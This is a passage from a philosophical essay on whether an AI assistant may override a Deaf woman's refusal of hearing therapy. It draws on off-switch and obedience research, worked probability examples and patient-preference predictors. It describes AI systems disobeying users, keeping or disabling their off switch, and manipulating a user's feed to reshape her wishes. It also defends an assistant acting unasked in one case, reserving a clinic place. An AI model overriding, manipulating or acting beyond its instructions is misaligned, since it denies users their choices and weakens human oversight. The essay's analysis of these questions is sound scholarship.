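A long series of low-impact actions could still get past these rules. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting* for a new life, which means facing the decision as one's own, and *drifting* into it through inertia or procedure. Suppose the assistant arranges a hearing test, then a genetic test, then a week off work, and Ruth taps "OK" each time because she is busy. She has noticed every step and could have reversed any of them, but she might reach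 the surgeon's office without having decided to go. Ullmann-Margalit recommended small steps to people who plan the steps themselves, but if an assistant plans them, it should say at the first step where they lead.

### How people feel about AI that acts

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 people about AI assistants that showed different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. ("Soft" here seems to refer to how far the assistant goes, whereas for Feinberg it depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary.) People resisted autonomous action even when they didn't think it reduced their autonomy, perhaps because they expected mistakes or like to be asked.

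*From Whether to How Much* (2025), a related study of 272 people by the same researcher, found that participants most often chose to delegate part of a task. This suggests that people don't object in principle to AI acting for them. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would answer routine website consent requests for a user and pass unclear or risky ones back to her. Ruth might welcome an assistant that turned down marketing from hearing clinics in the same way.

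None of these everyday cases is much like surgery. People who dislike an assistant acting unasked would presumably dislike it more after saying no. But the studies measure what people accept, which is weak evidence of what is permissible. People may accept some interference only because they haven't noticed it, as Mihale-Wilson's title implies.

### Why an uncertain AI would defer

AI researchers have studied a simplified version of the assistant's decision. In an *assistance game*, an AI tries to do what is best for a person by her own standards. It does not know exactly what those standards are, so it treats her choices as evidence about them.

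Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If she allows every action that is good for her and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

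This result depends on the robot being uncertain and on the person choosing well. A robot that was certain would wait only for a perfectly rational person. If her choice were as unrelated to her good as a coin toss, the robot would never do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, but that the same argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability." They are right, but an AI could still treat a disabled adult like the toddler if it decided that her circumstances had made her choices uninformative.

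In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from the series of orders she gives it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, an ideal robot does better for her on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying her. The worse her decisions, the more this robot can eventually gain for her.

But the ideal robot's model of the person includes everything she cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of these things obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models also included things she didn't care about obeyed more, and still did better than the blindly obedient robot. Milli and her colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

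Ruth's assistant could easily have the first kind of model. If it knows about her health, income and friends but gives no weight to arguing with her husband in sign language, her refusal will look like an error. Milli and her colleagues suggest a check in which the robot begins by obeying every order and counts how often its model would have rejected a person's first order. If this happens often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Ruth's assistant could run a similar check on two years of her choices. If it can't predict which invitations she accepts, it shouldn't trust its judgment that her refusal is a mistake.

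### What later work changed

Some later papers examined how a robot's certainty affects its deference to people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off if it is too sure of itself, but is useless if it is so unsure that it asks constantly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what that person wants.

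In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the original game's assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. They found that the AI should then sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows only whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and her AI knows only whether its code suits version 1 or version 2. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1 is worth 3 on the right computer and −1 on the wrong one. Code for version 2 is worth 5 on the right computer and −5 on the wrong one, where it causes a crash. If the AI always asks before running its code, she should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average value of 1. If it runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about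 version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI does better this way because version 1 code does little harm on the wrong computer, and because a question now tells her that the code is for version 2.

They could do better still by talking. If the AI told her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and her colleagues prove a general version of this: if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. (Partial communication is less reliable, and can even lead the AI to defer less.)

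This result favours leaving the decision to Ruth. The assistant can give her the trial results and its reasons, but she can't convey to it all she knows from 34 years of being deaf. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models much the same division of knowledge, in which only the person knows her values and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. But these models still base the authority to decide on who has the better information.

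### How much a refusal should count

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the therapy would improve Ruth's life by 10 units and a 0.3 chance that it would worsen it by 10. Before she answers, the therapy has an expected value of 7 − 3, or +4.

She then refuses. Suppose she would refuse 20% of the time if the therapy were good for her and 90% of the time if it were bad. The chance that it is good and she refuses is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the chance that it is bad and she refuses is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. Given her refusal, the chance that it is good is 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.27), or about 0.34, and overriding her has an expected value of about −3.2. Her refusal should therefore change the assistant's mind, even though it started out fairly confident.

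But suppose the assistant believes that Ruth would refuse 90% of the time either way, because she has learned not to want what she couldn't have. Then her refusal isn't evidence for either possibility, and overriding her still seems worth +4.

| Chance she refuses if it is good for her | Chance she refuses if it is bad for her | Chance it is good, given that she refused | Value of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
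| 20% | 90% | 0.34 | −3.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.56 | +1.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.70 | +4 |

If an AI ignores Ruth's refusal because her preference is adaptive, it in effect assumes the last row. That is a strong assumption, and calling her preference adaptive doesn't justify it. The climber who took up the cello had adapted too, but his love of the cello was still good evidence about what suited him. To justify overriding Ruth on these numbers, the AI would have to show that she had more than about a 39% chance of refusing a therapy that was good for her.

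The same assumption removes the reason to ask Ruth. If the first row is right, asking her and following her answer is worth 5.3, compared with 4 for going ahead without asking. If the last row is right, asking is worth only 0.4, because she would turn down nearly everything, good or bad. An AI that thought all Deaf people's refusals were adaptive would have no reason, within this model, to consult any of them.

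### What the numbers leave out

One could add a fixed penalty for violating Ruth's consent. If it were 5, overriding her would be worth −1 even in the last row. But a large enough expected benefit would still outweigh the penalty. If the possible gain and loss were 30 each, overriding her would be worth 12 before the penalty and 7 after it, so the assistant would go ahead.

The 0.7 could also be wrong. If the true chance were 0.5, overriding would gain nothing even in the last row, before subtracting anything for the lack of consent. Language models can underrate disabled people's lives, so an error is more likely to favour the therapy. The same bias could distort the other numbers. An AI that underrates deaf lives may conclude that many Deaf people are content only because they have adapted. Since an AI would override only when its estimate was high, overestimates would be disproportionately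 common among the cases in which it acted.

A more basic problem is that the model treats Ruth's refusal only as evidence about what is good for her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that *advance directives* "are *performative*, not merely evidentiary." Advance directives are the instructions people leave for their care in case they later can't decide. A directive is something like a vote, which election officials have to count even if they think the voter picked the worse candidate.

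Buchanan and Brock also regard a competent patient's present choice as an act of will. On this view, Ruth could refuse even if the assistant knew for certain that the therapy would be good for her. The model would produce the same result if overriding her carried an infinite penalty, but then the other numbers would have no effect.

### An AI that could change what she wants

An assistant that mustn't override Ruth's refusal might try to change her mind instead. It could fill her feed with videos of parents hearing their children for the first time, and stop showing her posts by contented Deaf people. If she then asked for the therapy, the assistant would be carrying out her wishes by providing it.

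*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI could come to do this without anyone intending it. In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

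Judging the system by Bob's original wishes, which seems the obvious remedy, has its own problems. If Ruth became curious about sound on her own, an assistant that followed her old wishes would try to talk her out of it. Carroll and his colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

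Carroll and his colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule. The AI may influence someone only if every set of preferences she could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as leaving her alone. This would protect Ruth, because her present preferences count against being talked into surgery. But it could also forbid much ordinary help, since some possible future self might object to almost anything. After comparing eight possible goals for an AI, they conclude that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. Too much caution would make a tutor or a therapist useless, but it seems a minor drawback when the alternative is engineering a desire for surgery.

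Later work suggests that the influence can be hard to see. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how warm, gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own idea, and concludes that apparent consent doesn't prove autonomy. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain. So if Ruth agreed to one consultation out of politeness, that alone might make her slightly keener on the next.

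An AI may also mistake its own guess for Ruth's wish. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motives from their behaviour and acts on them. Its designers warn that this could become paternalistic, and suggest letting users edit what it proposes. If Ruth watched three films about musicians, such a system might infer that she wants to hear, when she only watched them for an actor she likes.

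If the assistant could get Ruth to accept the therapy 95% of the time whether or not it was good for her, then by the earlier calculation her "yes" would be as uninformative as the "no" in the last row of the table.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

When a patient can't be asked, doctors usually ask her relatives what she would have chosen. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that relatives' own values and assumptions about life with dementia also seem to affect what they recommend.

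In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's choice from facts such as her age and religion. Doctors could use the estimate as a starting point for discussion, as a default that relatives could reject, or as a stronger default that only a compelling reason could override. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed a language model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and records.

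The first test of a machine-learning predictor was encouraging. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three models did better than the participants' partners, but even the best was right at most 70.6% of the time. Prediction is also difficult because preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

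Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, concede that nobody can fully check such predictions. The patient can't confirm them, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. They argue that the fair comparison is with relatives' judgments, which can't be fully checked either. This is a good reply when someone has to decide for a patient who left no instructions.

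*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient wrote something relevant, because people should read that instead. If she didn't, the predictor is unhelpful, because it fills the gap with what other people tend to say while sounding like her. Marchegiani would rather have AI find the patient's statements and show them to the family with their dates and context. This would be much easier to check, and the family could tell whether she had been joking. The argument may overlook that many small choices can reveal a pattern that no single message states, although the family could look at those choices too.

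Records can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records reflect institutions' perspectives and often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. A clinic's file might record that Ruth "declined treatment" but omit the reasons she gave.

Suppose Ruth were unconscious for a month after a car accident, and a predictor gave an 80% chance that a woman like her would want to hear. Her doctors should ignore the prediction because she has already refused the therapy, it can wait until she wakes, and a patient's stated wishes outrank any guess about them. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into helping people record such wishes in advance. Ruth's assistant could help her write down her refusal and her reasons now.

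### The best case for acting

A stronger argument for letting an AI act involves Paula, who refused partly because of the claim about balance. Suppose she asks her assistant to check the claim while she is at work. It finds that the claim is false and that in an hour the clinic will stop taking names for this year's free places. Paula's phone is in her locker. The assistant can reserve a place, which she can give up with one message, and tell her at once what it has done.

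If the AI does nothing, she may lose an option because of a lie she was already starting to doubt. The case resembles Mill's bridge because her refusal is uninformed, there is no time to reach her, and a reservation commits her to nothing.

Some writers on AI would add that an AI shouldn't automatically obey Paula's stated preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that preferences adapt to circumstances, so an AI that simply served them could be acting on the effects of entrenched discrimination. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that preferences are useful signs of people's values, but that AI shouldn't be aligned to the preferences themselves. Paula's school and employer helped produce her refusal, so an AI that deferred to it could be deferring to them.

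Reserving the place seems permissible because it leaves Paula free to say yes or no, provided she hasn't told the assistant to leave the matter alone. Writing to her mother or arranging surgery wouldn't keep both answers open. The argument from discrimination is a good reason to give Paula better options, but an AI that decided for her would be failing to consult her, as other institutions have.

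Buchanan and Brock's point would apply even to a future AI that predicted people's well-being almost perfectly. Someone who favors letting the AI act could cite Garber's model, in which an AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her. But if Ruth expected her assistant to overrule her, she would stop showing it her audiologist's letters, and its predictions would get worse.

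People can also authorise an AI to refuse their later instructions. In another example from Carroll and his colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order some anyway. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow. Suppose Ruth had changed her mind, booked the therapy, and told her assistant not to let her cancel in a late-night panic. At midnight before the operation, she tells it to cancel.

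*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends that an AI faced with a risky request should warn the user, then go ahead if she shows that she understands. Ruth's assistant could remind her of her instruction and ask her again at seven, as long as she could still cancel then. If she still wants to cancel, it should cancel immediately, even if it is sure she is only frightened.
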